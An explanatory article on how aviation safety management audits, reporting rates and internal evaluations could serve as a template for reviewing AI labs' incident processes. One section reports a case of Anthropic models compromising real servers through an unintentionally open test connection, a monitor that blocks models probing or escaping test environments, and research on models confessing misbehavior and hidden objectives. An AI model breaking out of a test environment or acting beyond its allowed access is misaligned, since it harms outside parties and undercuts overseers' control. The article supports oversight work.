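# Aviation safety management system audits as a template for reviewing AI incident processes

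## How airlines manage safety and what an AI incident process is

A safety management system (SMS) is an organization's formal arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risks, checking that the controls work and training staff. Aviation regulators require airlines to have one. Much of it depends on staff disclosing their own mistakes, so an airline also has to check whether crews report what goes wrong, whether anyone acts on the reports, and whether the fixes last. Airlines do this through internal and external audits and by comparing what pilots report with what the aircraft recorded.

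Companies that develop large AI models (AI labs) now have processes for handling unwanted events involving those models, but they have much less practice at checking whether the processes work. The airline methods are a possible template, but judging how much of it applies to AI labs requires knowing what airlines do.

### The four components of an SMS

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, describes the four parts of a safety management system (SMS) in its guidance for airlines, *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024). They are safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. The example of an invented airline with a real problem shows how these parts fit together.

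Unstable approaches are one safety problem that airlines manage. An approach is stable when the aircraft flies the last stretch before landing at the right speed and on the right path, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. If the approach is not stable in time, the crew should break off, climb away and try again, which pilots call a go-around. Of the accidents that the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted between 2012 and 2016, 61% happened during approach and landing, and 16% of those involved an unstable approach, according to *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method*.

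Management uses policy to set objectives and assign responsibilities. The invented airline's chief executive signs a document that makes the head of flight operations answerable for how crews fly approaches and promises not to punish pilots who report honest mistakes.

Risk management resembles design work. Staff describe how the operation runs, identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, and decide what to do about it. For example, when the airline's crews keep arriving too high and too fast at one airport, flight operations writes a new procedure that requires them to slow down and lower the wheels earlier, and to go around if the aircraft is not stable at 1,000 feet.

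Six months later, the airline has to check whether the procedure helped, a step called safety assurance. When the number of unstable approaches has not changed, the FAA's guidance bases the next step on the cause. If crews are skipping the procedure or were never trained in it, the airline corrects that. If crews follow it correctly and still arrive too fast, perhaps because air traffic controllers keep them high until late, the procedure itself is wrong and has to go back to risk management to be redesigned. The flowchart on the FAA's *Safety Management System* web page shows this return with an arrow.

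Promotion covers training and communication. The airline adds the airport to its simulator sessions and sends pilots a bulletin on what it changed and which reports prompted the change. The bulletin matters because pilots who never hear what became of their reports have little reason to write another.

### Two accounts of the same flight

Say a captain at this airline lands after an approach that was still too fast at 800 feet. The airline can have two accounts of the event, one from the captain's own safety report and one from the aircraft's recorded data. Routinely analyzing that data to find where flights went outside set limits is called flight data monitoring (FDM), or flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) at US airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, requires operators of airplanes over 27,000 kilograms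 to have such a program. The FAA does not, though it approves programs that airlines set up voluntarily.

The recording includes speed, height and flap position, whether or not anyone reported the flight. Software can apply the same rule to every landing and count the events that meet it. The European regulator EASA, for instance, counts an approach as unstable if it meets set criteria for instability anywhere between 1,000 feet and the ground. But the recording doesn't explain why an event happened. It doesn't show whether the copilot spoke up or whether the captain had slept, and software that searches it finds only the kinds of event for which somebody has written a limit.

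A pilot's report can help explain why an approach became unstable. *Exploring unstable approaches* drew on 195 near-miss reports from a single airline. Some of the factors it found, such as trouble controlling speed, would also appear in flight data. It also found that communication, coordination and briefings mattered, which leave little or no evidence in airspeed data. The reports cannot show how many unstable approaches the airline had, because a report exists only if a pilot noticed the event, thought it worth the effort of reporting and was willing to sign the report.

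Cross-checking the two accounts shows what each one missed. It also gives a reporting rate, the share of recorded events for which someone also filed a report.

### Just culture

Pilots can easily lose their willingness to report mistakes. When a captain lands too fast, only the captain and first officer can explain why, and their explanation may show that both were at fault. If the airline reprimands them for it, they have good reason to stay silent next time. The airline would still have the speed data, but it would not know why they landed too fast.

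Just culture is the aviation industry's policy of not punishing honest mistakes that staff report, while still punishing recklessness. The FAA wants employees to disclose errors without fear of reprisal, except where the cause was intentional misconduct or gross negligence. This exception is necessary but hard to apply. For example, a pilot who continues an unstable approach breaks a written rule, but a manager could see this as either a misjudgment under heavy workload or willful disregard. The pilot has to guess which when deciding whether to report it.

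Recordings add to the worry because they can expose a pilot who stayed silent. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that Charbonneau, vice chairman of the National Business Aviation Association's safety committee, told a seminar that flight data monitoring carries a stigma as "a tool to single out individual pilots". The monitoring program he was presenting prohibits that use in its service agreement with participants. A contractual promise is stronger than a spoken one, but pilots will presumably judge either by how the first colleague to rely on it is treated.

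### Inspection, audit and internal evaluation

Airlines have several ways to check whether their safety management works, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. The definitions here come from an appendix to the FAA's *Internal Evaluation Programs* (2018), guidance for airlines that review themselves.

In an inspection, an evaluator observes one event or action to see whether people follow the correct procedure. For example, the evaluator might sit behind the pilots on a single flight and watch whether they check their speed at 1,000 feet. The FAA considers inspections of limited use on their own because spot checks "do little more than identify symptoms of potential problems."

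An audit is a planned review that compares how work is done with the procedures for doing it. An auditor might pull every unstable-approach report from the last quarter and check whether flight operations answered each one within the time its manual allows. If it did not, the auditor records a finding, which is a conclusion that a stated standard is not being met. The FAA uses the term "concern" for something that is not yet a finding but looks likely to become one. Findings and concerns both need evidence that someone else can verify.

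In an internal evaluation, people in the organization who do not run a function review its policies, procedures and systems to identify weaknesses before they become findings. An evaluator of the same reporting process would ask whether the manual's deadline makes sense, whether the department has enough analysts to meet it, and whether pilots are reporting at all.

The FAA's definitions of audit and evaluation overlap. It treats "evaluation" as a synonym for "systems audit", and elsewhere in the same appendix it lists system audits as one category of audit. But checking whether practice follows a manual is different from checking whether the manual is good. For example, an airline can answer every report on time and pass the audit even if its process captures only one in ten unstable approaches.

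### Who checks whom

Under the FAA's guidance, the managers who run a process are also responsible for its safety performance. Internal evaluators, who have direct access to senior management, provide a second layer of review. They may comment on a department's plan for correcting a finding, but the department writes the plan and carries it out. If evaluators wrote the plan, they would later have to evaluate their own work.

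Auditors from outside the company also check airlines. Since 2001, IATA has led the development of the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which holds airlines to one common set of standards. National regulators also inspect and audit license holders to verify that they continue to meet the requirements, a task that ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) calls surveillance. ICAO, in turn, has audited its member states' ability to oversee safety since 1999.

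Reviewers further from the cockpit are more independent but see less detail. An IATA auditor has no stake in the flight department's reputation, but works largely from the airline's records. If pilots stop reporting and nobody looks at the recordings, four layers of reviewers could in principle examine the same orderly but nearly empty records.

### An AI incident process, step by step

An AI incident process is the set of steps an AI lab follows to detect, report, assess, escalate and correct unwanted events involving its models. For example, a lab might test a new model's hacking skills by having it attack dummy computers in an environment meant to be sealed off. If the environment has a live internet connection by mistake, the model could break into a real company's server. Something close to this happened at Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. A misunderstanding with a testing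 partner left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The first stage is detection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among the channels through which the company may learn of an incident. In the example, an engineer reads the transcript, the log of what the model wrote and did, and notices an address that does not belong to the dummy network. She reports it to the lab's response team, which assesses whether it counts as an incident and how severe it is. The severity determines how far up the lab's hierarchy the matter is escalated. At this stage the security chief would hear of it, and lawyers would start working out whether the lab must notify an authority.

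To correct the problem, the team quickly cuts the connection, then does the slower work of finding out how it came to be open, looking for other tests with the same fault, and making a change to prevent a recurrence. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts model actions into acceptable and suspect, to watch for models probing or escaping a test environment. It blocks suspect actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

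Few labs publish even this much about their procedures. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) read the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers for *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. About half indicated a dedicated framework for responding to incidents, and four explicitly described a way for employees to escalate concerns. Internal practice may well be better than the published documents suggest. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls current response practices "fragmented and sometimes improvised". Improvised responses are hard to audit because an auditor needs a written procedure to compare the work with.

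### Who stands in the pilot's place

In an airline, the person who files the report was at the controls, whereas the engineer in the example only happened to read one transcript. The lab may produce far more transcripts than its staff could read. Labs still rely on employees to notice problems. A risk report from Anthropic, for example, lists informal monitoring during ordinary internal use alongside automated review and reports from outside users.

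The model was present throughout, which makes it the closer match to the pilot. Researchers have tried to train models to report their own misbehavior, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes the attempts. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer, and rewarded honesty in the confession independently of success at the task. This resembles just culture, in that confessing does not reduce the model's reward for the task. The confessions missed few misbehaviors. Li and colleagues trained models to admit simple factual errors, and found that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

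A model can confess only if it recognizes that it has something to confess. In the Anthropic cases, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A model that believed those instructions would have seen nothing to report. Pilots also fail to report problems they don't recognize, which is one reason airlines do not rely on pilots' reports alone.

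### What an auditor would need to know

Microsoft's incident data suggests how much automated detection can miss. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of incidents in the company's generative-AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The incidents were mostly slow or failing services rather than dangerous model behavior, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the exact numbers probably do not carry over to safety incidents at a lab today. But a lab can apply the same reasoning, which treats each human report as an alarm that the monitors missed and so provides a rough cross-check. Incidents that both the monitors and people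 missed are not in the database, so no percentage calculated from it can include them.

An auditor who finds few incidents in a lab's file cannot tell from the file whether the lab had few incidents or noticed few. Checking that staff handled each listed incident according to the plan would not tell her either. To test whether the process catches what it should, an auditor at the invented airline could count the unstable approaches in last month's flight recordings and see how many no pilot had reported. At a lab, she would probably use the transcripts, but these have no airspeed to compare with a limit, so a person or another model must first judge whether a passage is an incident.

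## What ICAO and FAA rules require of safety assurance

ICAO standards and FAA rules require an airline to measure its own safety performance and check that its risk controls work, but they leave most of the methods to the airline. Neither requires it to count how many of its recorded events its pilots reported.

### The three ICAO elements

ICAO's safety management standards are in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Appendix 2 divides the four components of an SMS into twelve elements, which are minimum requirements. The safety assurance component has three elements: measuring and monitoring safety performance (3.1), managing change (3.2) and improving the SMS itself (3.3).

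Element 3.1 changed under Amendment 2, which ICAO's council adopted in June 2025 and which became applicable on 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025). Under the old text, an airline needed the means to verify its safety performance against its own indicators (numbers it tracks, such as unstable approaches per thousand landings) and targets, and to validate the effectiveness of its risk controls. The new text requires the airline to measure and monitor its safety performance, measure and monitor its progress toward its safety objectives, and validate the effectiveness of its risk controls.

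An airline can make progress toward a safety objective even if a procedure it introduced has no effect. Suppose the invented airline's objective is to have fewer unstable approaches, and after a year the total has fallen. The total may have fallen because the airline now flies less often to the airport where crews kept arriving too fast, while the new approach procedure there has done nothing. The airline would find this out only by carrying out the third duty.

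Indicators and targets now appear in a note that refers to ICAO's guidance, including on the "appropriate use" of targets. This seems to let an airline track an indicator without committing to a target value.

The same note, like the old one, describes internal audit as "one means" of monitoring compliance and validating risk controls. An audit of the new approach procedure could establish that crews follow it, but finding out whether approaches became more stable requires examining the approaches themselves.

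Amendment 2 barely changes the other two elements. Under 3.2, the airline must identify changes that could affect safety risk, such as a new aircraft type, and manage the risks they bring. Under 3.3, it must monitor and assess its SMS processes to maintain or improve the system's effectiveness. Of the three elements, 3.3 comes closest to requiring an audit of the incident process, because pilot reporting is an SMS process. However, 3.3 is only one sentence long and doesn't specify how or how often to do the assessment.

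Regulators have a new duty that may partly make up for this. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a set of briefing slides, explains that states must now periodically assess the SMS of each airline they oversee and monitor its safety performance. Previously, ICAO only recommended that states review an airline's performance. ICAO's standards apply to airlines only through states, which write their own rules and may notify ICAO of differences. ICAO expects the industry to need two to five years to implement the restructured performance provisions.

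### The data an airline must collect under Part 5

The US rule is Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 5), which the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2025) reproduces. Subpart D covers safety assurance, and section 5.71(a) lists eight things that an airline's arrangements for collecting safety data must include. The examples below are for the invented airline.

| Item | What the rule requires | Example |
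|---|---|---|
| (1) | Monitoring of operational processes | The chief pilot reviews go-arounds and crew reports every week |
| (2) | Monitoring of the operational environment for changes | Staff notice that controllers now keep arrivals high for longer |
| (3) | Auditing of operational processes and systems | An auditor checks whether crews follow the new approach procedure |
| (4) | Evaluations of the SMS and of operational processes and systems | A reviewer asks whether approach reports ever lead to changes |
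| (5) | Investigations of incidents and accidents | An investigator works out why an aircraft ran off the runway |
| (6) | Investigations of reports of possible non-compliance with regulations or the airline's own risk controls | A manager follows up a report that a crew should have gone around and did not |
| (7) | A confidential system for employees to report hazards, incidents and ideas without concern of reprisal | A first officer reports a fast approach |
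| (8) | Investigations of hazard notifications from outside | The airline looks into a manufacturer's warning about a navigation database |

The rule lists auditing and evaluation separately because different people do them for different readers. Under the FAA's guidance, auditors may not audit their own work, but they may audit colleagues in the same department. An evaluation is "typically an independent review". It uses all the available data, including the department's audits, to describe safety performance to the accountable executive, who has final authority over the operation and its money. A pilot in flight operations can audit approaches often and knows what to look for, but is badly placed to tell the chief executive that flight operations is poorly run. If the rule combined the two, an airline could satisfy it with departmental audits alone.

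The FAA's guidance mentions independence, but the guidance does not have the force of law, and section 5.71 does not use the word. Large airlines may have an internal evaluation office, but the guidance allows the owner of a small company to carry out both the audits and the evaluations.

Confidential reporting covers what planned reviews miss. Auditors and evaluators look where someone decided in advance they should. The FAA argues that frontline employees are best placed to notice the unexpected, which may not be in any audit plan.

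The reporting system must be confidential but need not be anonymous. In a confidential system, a trusted person removes the reporter's name before the report reaches the manager who must fix the problem, and can go back to the reporter with questions. If someone complains anonymously about rushed approaches, nobody can ask them which runway or crew was involved. The guidance also mentions the national reporting system that NASA runs, which offers certificated staff such as pilots limited immunity from penalties. But the airline never learns that an employee has filed a report with NASA, so it cannot investigate.

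### From data to correction

Section 5.71(b) requires the airline to analyze everything it gathers under the eight items, along with "any other relevant data" on its operations. An airline that chooses to run a flight data program would presumably have to analyze those recordings too. The FAA warns in its guidance that organizations commonly treat each employee report, audit finding or investigation in isolation, and it advises them to look for patterns across sources. Because this is advice and not a requirement, it would be hard to fault an airline under the wording of the rule if it analyzed its pilot reports and flight data in separate offices and never compared them.

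Section 5.73 requires the airline to assess its safety performance against its safety objectives, with reviews by the accountable executive. The assessment must cover whether staff comply with the risk controls, whether the controls work, how well the SMS performs, and whether new hazards have appeared. The airline must then put any new hazards and ineffective controls through its risk management process again. Section 5.75 requires the airline to have a process for correcting deficiencies found in the assessment. The rule sets no interval for assessments. The airline must keep the outputs of its assurance processes for at least five years, so a later auditor can review them.

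The FAA's guidance illustrates these steps with a case at a fictional company, Flyslow Aviation. An employee reports confidentially that a technician received an uncalibrated tool. The manager responsible sees a possible breach of regulations, discloses it to the FAA and starts an investigation. Flyslow learns from old audit records and staff interviews that the tool room has moved from manual to computer tracking since the last audit. It treats the problem as a new hazard, designs new controls and sets an objective of issuing fewer uncalibrated tools. It tracks the tools for a set period, finds no further cases and closes the matter.

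In this example, the audit program could not have caught the problem in time because the tracking system changed between audits. A technician noticed the problem and was willing to report it. The ending is less convincing, because "no further cases" is rather poor evidence unless Flyslow checked the tools instead of only waiting for another report.

### Who must comply, and by when

Part 5 originally applied only to airlines. A revision that took effect on 28 May 2024 extended it to charter operators, air tour companies and certain aircraft manufacturers. The extension covers nearly 1,850 charter operators and more than 700 air tour providers, according to King Air Magazine's *Affected Operators Should Act Now on Expanded SMS Mandate*.

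Airlines that already had an SMS had until 28 May 2025 to revise it. The FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes* notes that they did not have to submit the revised system for acceptance, but they must supply evidence of compliance on request. Existing charter and air tour operators have until 28 May 2027 to put an SMS in place and declare that it complies. Manufacturers already covered in May 2024 had to submit a plan by 28 November 2024 and must carry it out by 28 May 2027. New applicants in all three groups need an SMS from the start.

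A company whose only pilot does all the safety-related work does not need a confidential reporting system. *Business Aviation Insider* (2026), published by the business aviation trade association NBAA, describes communication and reporting in such one-person companies as the only exceptions to the requirements.

The US requirements appear not to have changed since April 2024. The FAA's August 2025 text contains no later amendment, and a copy of its *Requirements for commuter and on-demand operations* checked in February 2026 still gave the 2027 deadline. In August 2026, Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026) gave the same deadline and reported that most operators had not yet said they would meet it.

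### Present, suitable, operating, effective

Part 5 has no grades. An airline either meets a requirement or does not. But a reporting system can exist in a manual and nowhere else, and several regulators use a four-step scale to separate that case from a system that works. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017) defines the steps:

- **Present:** the organization has documented the feature.
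- **Suitable:** the feature fits the organization's size, nature and complexity and the risk in what it does.
- **Operating:** the feature is in use and produces an output.
- **Effective:** the feature achieves the desired outcome and has a positive safety impact.

SM ICG, an international group of regulators, built the same scale into a shared tool, the *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2019). CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, adopted that tool and, in *Safety management system SMS evaluation tool and guidance*, presents it as part of a move away from oversight based only on compliance. Masson's *EASA publishes Management System Assessment Tool Edition 2.0* (2023) reports that EASA published a second edition of its own tool in September 2023, which organizations can also use to assess themselves. The scale does not depend on anything specific to aircraft. The NHVR, Australia's heavy truck regulator,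 also uses it in its *SMS framework*, and an AI lab could grade its incident process in the same way.

### Grading an employee reporting system

Inspectors in North Macedonia use the national CAA's *Management System audit checklist* (2026) to apply European rules. The checklist describes what a reporting system looks like at each grade and lists evidence to look for. It covers both the events that European law requires to be reported and those for which reporting is voluntary.

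At the invented airline, the system is present if the manual describes a confidential way to file both kinds of report, a database to hold them, a way to reply to the people who file them, and who is responsible for what. An inspector can establish this from the manual and a few job descriptions, even if no pilot has ever filed a report.

The inspector judges whether the reporting system is suitable by looking at how easily staff can reach and use it. A locked box may be enough for a small company with one hangar. An airline with crews at a dozen bases probably needs something that works on a phone. Contractors, such as baggage handlers, also need a way to report.

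A reporting system is operating if reports come in and the airline answers them, even when it decides to take no action. To check this, the inspector could trace a sample of reports from filing to reply. She would also ask pilots which events they must report, since a system can handle many reports even when many of its users misunderstand it.

Evidence for "effective" is harder to get. Staff should express trust in the system, the reports should be relevant, and managers should be using them to make decisions. The inspector might ask which reports led to the new approach procedure and look for them in the file. Under the checklist, she also looks at whether pilots report their own errors, including events "where no one was watching". If every report in the file is about a controller's mistake or a broken seat, pilots are using the system but disclosing little about their own errors.

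A few items on the checklist rely less on what staff choose to disclose. When air traffic control or an airport reports an event involving the airline, the inspector checks that the airline has an internal report of it too. This check needs no flight data. The inspector also checks whether the airline verifies the accuracy of reports against flight data, or by other means if it has none.

Crews must also file a retrospective report when flight data monitoring detects a significant incident that they should have reported and did not. These late reports give the airline the pilots' explanation, but they can also hide the original failure to report, because every serious recorded event then has a report in the database. An airline that wants to know its reporting rate has to count reports before it asks for the missing ones, or mark which ones came late.

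### No minimum reporting rate

An airline can meet these requirements even if its pilots report few of the events that occur. Suppose the invented airline's software finds 200 unstable approaches in a year and its pilots reported 20 of them, a reporting rate of 10%. At a second airline, the software also finds 200, but the pilots reported 160. Both airlines have a confidential reporting system, audits, evaluations and a yearly review by the chief executive, and both could comply with Part 5. Someone who read only the reports would think the first airline had one-eighth as many unstable approaches as the second.

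There is a reasonable case for leaving the rate to the operator. Part 5 covers both major airlines and companies with a handful of staff, and the FAA says in its guidance that the rule defines what an organization must accomplish, not how. An airline without flight data monitoring, which is voluntary in the US, would also struggle to calculate a rate.

Even where recordings exist, airlines could easily game a legal minimum. They choose the limits that define a recorded event, and the North Macedonia CAA already has inspectors check that those limits are not too high. An airline at risk of missing the minimum could raise its limits so that fewer events counted, or press pilots to report events the software would detect anyway. Pressing pilots would increase the rate without producing more reports of fatigue or poor communication, which recorders don't capture.

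These arguments are strong against a minimum but much weaker against requiring airlines that have flight data to measure the rate. Under section 5.73, an airline assesses itself against objectives it chose, and if it never made reporting an objective, it may never find out that nine in ten unstable approaches go unreported. Inspectors might not find out either, because a grade of "effective" rests largely on interviews, and pilots who do not trust the reporting system may not trust the inspector.

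Part 5 requires companies that hold both the design and the production approval for an aircraft to send the FAA a summary of their confidential employee reports every six months, but it doesn't require this of airlines. With that as a partial precedent, a rule could require airlines with flight data to calculate their reporting rate and show it to inspectors, with no pass mark. The main risk is that inspectors would come to treat a low rate as a failure anyway, which would again give airlines a reason to loosen their limits.

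## The airline's internal evaluation program

Part 5 requires an airline to evaluate its SMS but does not specify how. The FAA's *Internal Evaluation Programs*, which supplied the definitions of audit and evaluation used so far, describes one method. The airline sets up a small office whose staff review every department on a schedule, record what they find and check that the department fixes any problems. The guidance includes a sample manual for a large airline.

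The FAA does not require airlines to have an internal evaluation program, but an airline may use one to meet the evaluation duty in section 5.71. The FAA will give advice on the program but neither approves nor accepts it. The previous version of its guidance, *Air Carrier Internal Evaluation Programs* (2006), was written for airlines and charter operators, while the current version is for any organization operating under FAA rules. The Department of Defense (DOD) requires airlines that carry passengers or cargo for the US military to have a program it finds acceptable, and a military review board can suspend an airline from its contracts.

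Other airlines also have an incentive to evaluate themselves. If evaluators find a violation and the airline discloses it to the FAA and meets certain conditions, the FAA closes the case without a fine. If FAA inspectors discover it first, the airline may face enforcement. This rewards airlines for looking for violations, but gives them less reason to look for problems that break no regulation, such as a reporting system that pilots ignore.

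### The evaluation cycle

The cycle starts with a schedule. An airline can choose its own intervals, but the FAA advises evaluating every area at least once every three years. The sample manual is much stricter. Flight operations, maintenance, cabin service and customer service each get a focused evaluation every quarter, which might cover records in the first quarter and manuals in the second. Every airport station gets three reviews a year, but at stations with fewer than 250,000 boarding passengers a year, the station's own staff carry out two of them. The smallest stations therefore get the least independent scrutiny.

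Besides planned evaluations, the schedule should leave room for special evaluations, which senior managers order when a trend or an FAA concern worries them, and follow-up evaluations, which check whether a department did what it promised and whether the fix worked.

When evaluators report a finding, the responsible department writes a corrective action plan. The plan describes the problem and how it was found, analyzes the root cause, and lists the fixes, the timetable and who will carry out each step. The FAA wants the root cause to be a defect in the system, not in a person. For example, if pilots' reports went unanswered because the only analyst was on leave, the defect is that nobody could stand in for her. In the sample manual, an audit stays open in the airline's database until the department has completed every corrective action, and closing it automatically schedules a follow-up.

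Senior management (the chief executive, president, chief operating officer or someone with equivalent authority to get problems fixed) reviews the results at least once a year. Each review starts with what managers agreed to do last time. The FAA also wants the program to assess whether these reviews are effective, which puts evaluators in the delicate position of judging how well their chief executive follows up.

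### Classes of finding and the risk matrix

The sample manual sorts findings into five classes. The deadlines run from the day evaluators present their report to the department.

| Class | Meaning | Written corrective plan due |
|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance | The airline is breaking a regulation | Within 15 days |
| Nonconformance | Staff are not following the airline's documented procedures | Within 15 days |
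| Safety-related concern | Nothing is in breach, but the problem may affect safety | Within 30 days if the risk factor is 2 |
| Quality-related concern | Nothing is in breach, but the problem points to a weakness in the quality system | Within 30 days if the risk factor is 2 |
| Observation | A comment | Within 30 days if the risk factor is 2 |

The manual calls all five "findings", although only the first two are failures to meet a standard. Evaluators also give each one a risk factor, which they read from a grid of severity and likelihood:

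| Severity | Remote | Occasional | Probable | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Marginal | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophic | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Catastrophic" covers accidents with deaths or serious injuries, and "critical" covers accidents or serious incidents with injuries or moderate damage to the aircraft. "Marginal" includes minor injuries and deficiencies that lead to poor performance. A risk factor of 1 requires immediate correction and a call to the department's vice president, whatever the class. A risk factor of 3 is acceptable without further action, so the rating determines whether a problem that breaks no rule requires a response.

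The manual also lists the minimum that evaluators must cover in each department. The flight operations list has 30 items, including trends from flight data with crews' identities removed and information from the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), through which employees voluntarily report safety problems. The manual contains no instruction to compare the two, and matching individual reports to recorded flights requires separate arrangements. The maintenance and cabin service lists also include ASAP information. The customer service list, which covers cargo as well as weight and balance, includes no employee reports.

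### Evaluating a reporting process

Suppose an evaluator at the invented airline reviews how it handles pilots' event reports. The manual gives the safety office seven days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to tell the pilot its decision. Pilots filed 480 reports last year.

The auditor draws 60 reports at random from the database herself, because a folder picked by the safety office would probably contain its best work. She checks the dates on each report to see how long the pilot waited for a decision. Where the office promised a change, she asks to see the new bulletin or training record rather than relying on a ticked box. Nine pilots, or 15% of the sample, waited more than 30 days, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 26%. This shows that the office sometimes misses its deadline, but the sample is too small to show whether a result of 10% next year would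 mean the office had improved.

She then counts reports by base and by aircraft type. One base flew 6,000 flights and filed no reports. The airline's other bases flew 120,000 flights and filed 480, or one for every 250 flights. At that rate the first base would have filed about 24, so the lack of reports is very unlikely to be chance. Its pilots may have easier routes, settle problems with the base manager in person, or be afraid of him. She interviews some of them and asks for the base's flight data trends. If the trends show unstable approaches, the pilots had something to report. She doesn't need pilots' names to check the trends, because she is only counting events at the base.

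The late decisions break the airline's own procedure but no regulation, so they are a nonconformance. She rates their severity as marginal and their likelihood as probable, which gives a risk factor of 2. The safety office has 15 days to write a plan regardless of the rating.

The silent base is harder to assess. If neither the regulations nor the manual requires pilots to file these reports, the base has broken no rule, and she records a safety-related concern. To rate it, she has to estimate the severity of events that nobody has reported. A rating of marginal and remote gives a factor of 3, which requires no action, while critical and probable gives a factor of 1, which requires the airline to act at once. She chooses critical and occasional, because a fast approach can end with an aircraft off the runway. That gives a factor of 2 and a 30-day deadline, twice as long as the deadline for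 the late decisions, although the silent base is probably the bigger problem.

Another evaluator could have given the base a 3 without breaking any rule in the manual. The score therefore depends a lot on whether the evaluator can annoy the people she is evaluating without suffering for it.

### The evaluator's boss

In the sample manual, the director of safety sets up the reporting system, keeps the incident database and investigates incidents. The head of internal evaluation reports "directly through" this director to the chief executive and the board's safety committee. The director also approves the evaluation budget and any change to the program's procedures. When the director is away, the head of internal evaluation fills in.

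This arrangement is reasonable for most of the airline. The director of safety does not run flights or repair aircraft, so evaluators can criticize flight operations or maintenance without criticizing their own boss. But they can't criticize the reporting system without criticizing the director. In the example, the nine late decisions came from the director's office. On a strict reading, a review of the reporting system by these evaluators is not independent enough to meet the FAA's definition of an evaluation.

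The manual has some safeguards. The head of evaluation prepares quarterly and annual reports for senior management and the board committee, and presents the findings in person at a management meeting each December. The manual does not rule out the director of safety softening the reports before senior management and the board committee see them, which would weaken this safeguard. A separate internal audit department checks the evaluation program's controls every two years. The FAA also recommends an independent outside review of the program, but does not specify who should do it or how often.

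A simple improvement would be to have the internal audit department evaluate the reporting system and send its report straight to the board committee. An AI lab whose head of incident response supervises the reviewers could do the same.

### Root causes and corrective actions at American Airlines

Outsiders rarely see the results of internal evaluations, because records kept on an airline's premises are not normally public. Government audits give an indirect view, since they examine the same kinds of work: finding root causes, rating risks and closing corrective actions.

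*FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls* (2021), an audit of the FAA by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), examined 60 randomly selected cases in which the FAA had asked American Airlines to correct maintenance problems. For 171 of the 185 violations in those cases, American had not identified what the auditors considered the true root cause.

In 50 of the 171 cases, the airline gave no cause or merely repeated the facts. When the FAA asked why unidentified aircraft parts were lying on a recycling bin and on top of lockers, American replied that the parts had been on the recycling bin and that it could not determine why. In the other 121 cases, it blamed human error, once giving the root cause as "complacency of the Supervisor."

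The total is somewhat harsh because the FAA guidance that rules out human error as a root cause dates from October 2020, after the period the auditors sampled. The auditors argue that industry practice already agreed with the guidance, but the 50 cases with no real answer look weak with or without it. Errors in maintenance records also appeared in 29 of the 60 cases, which suggests that earlier fixes had not worked. American could do better when it investigated properly, as it did after mechanics recorded excessive pressure in hot tires. It found that their manual did not clearly explain that the pressure in hot tires may exceed the normal maximum.

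The FAA accepted all 394 corrective actions that American proposed and closed 20 of them before the airline could have carried them out. In one case, eight of 19 actions were still up to five and a half months from completion. The sample manual's rule that an audit stays open until every action is complete would prevent this, provided someone checks that the actions have been completed.

### Risk ratings that reduced the pressure to act

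American rated 141 of 193 findings as low or very low risk. One finding rated very low was that a mechanic had recorded tire pressure checks without ever using a gauge. In another case, an aircraft flew for 877 days with an emergency slide that did not work. American put the slide in its "accident or incident" category, which produced a moderate rating and required a director to approve the response. The DOT OIG auditors found that the "airworthiness" category could have produced a serious rating, which would have gone to a vice president or higher.

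DOT OIG's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) reports that Southwest pilots filed a growing number of safety reports about wrong figures for aircraft weight and balance, which led the FAA to open an investigation. Southwest submitted an analysis showing that errors under 1,500 pounds did not affect safety. The FAA did not accept this as a definition of "accurate", but it required Southwest to keep reporting only errors above 1,500 pounds.

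Between March 2018 and July 2019, Southwest had more than 4,000 weight errors of at least 300 pounds. Each month it reported between seven and 24 errors over 1,500 pounds, and the largest was nearly 7,000 pounds. Errors were falling, but the airline was still breaking the regulation almost two years after the FAA learned of the problem. The pilots had reported the problem, but the FAA delayed its correction by accepting a risk assessment in place of compliance.

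Southwest also skipped a required risk assessment for a major change to pilot training. The FAA approved the new program without asking to see one.

### How hard the reviewers looked

The FAA reviewed American's SMS three times in little more than a year, with very different results. In January 2020, one inspector used a 21-question checklist and reported one finding. Late that year, one inspector answered six broad questions from headquarters without collecting new data and reported no findings. Between October 2020 and March 2021, a team of six used the same 21-question checklist and reported 27 findings across 19 of the questions.

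American's SMS is unlikely to have got that much worse in a few months. The FAA attributed the difference to each team member covering specific parts of the system and to the team working around the checklist's wording to look more closely. The effects of these two factors can't be separated, so the result doesn't show that six inspectors are 27 times as good as one. Still, it shows that a clean review may reflect the reviewer's method more than the state of the airline.

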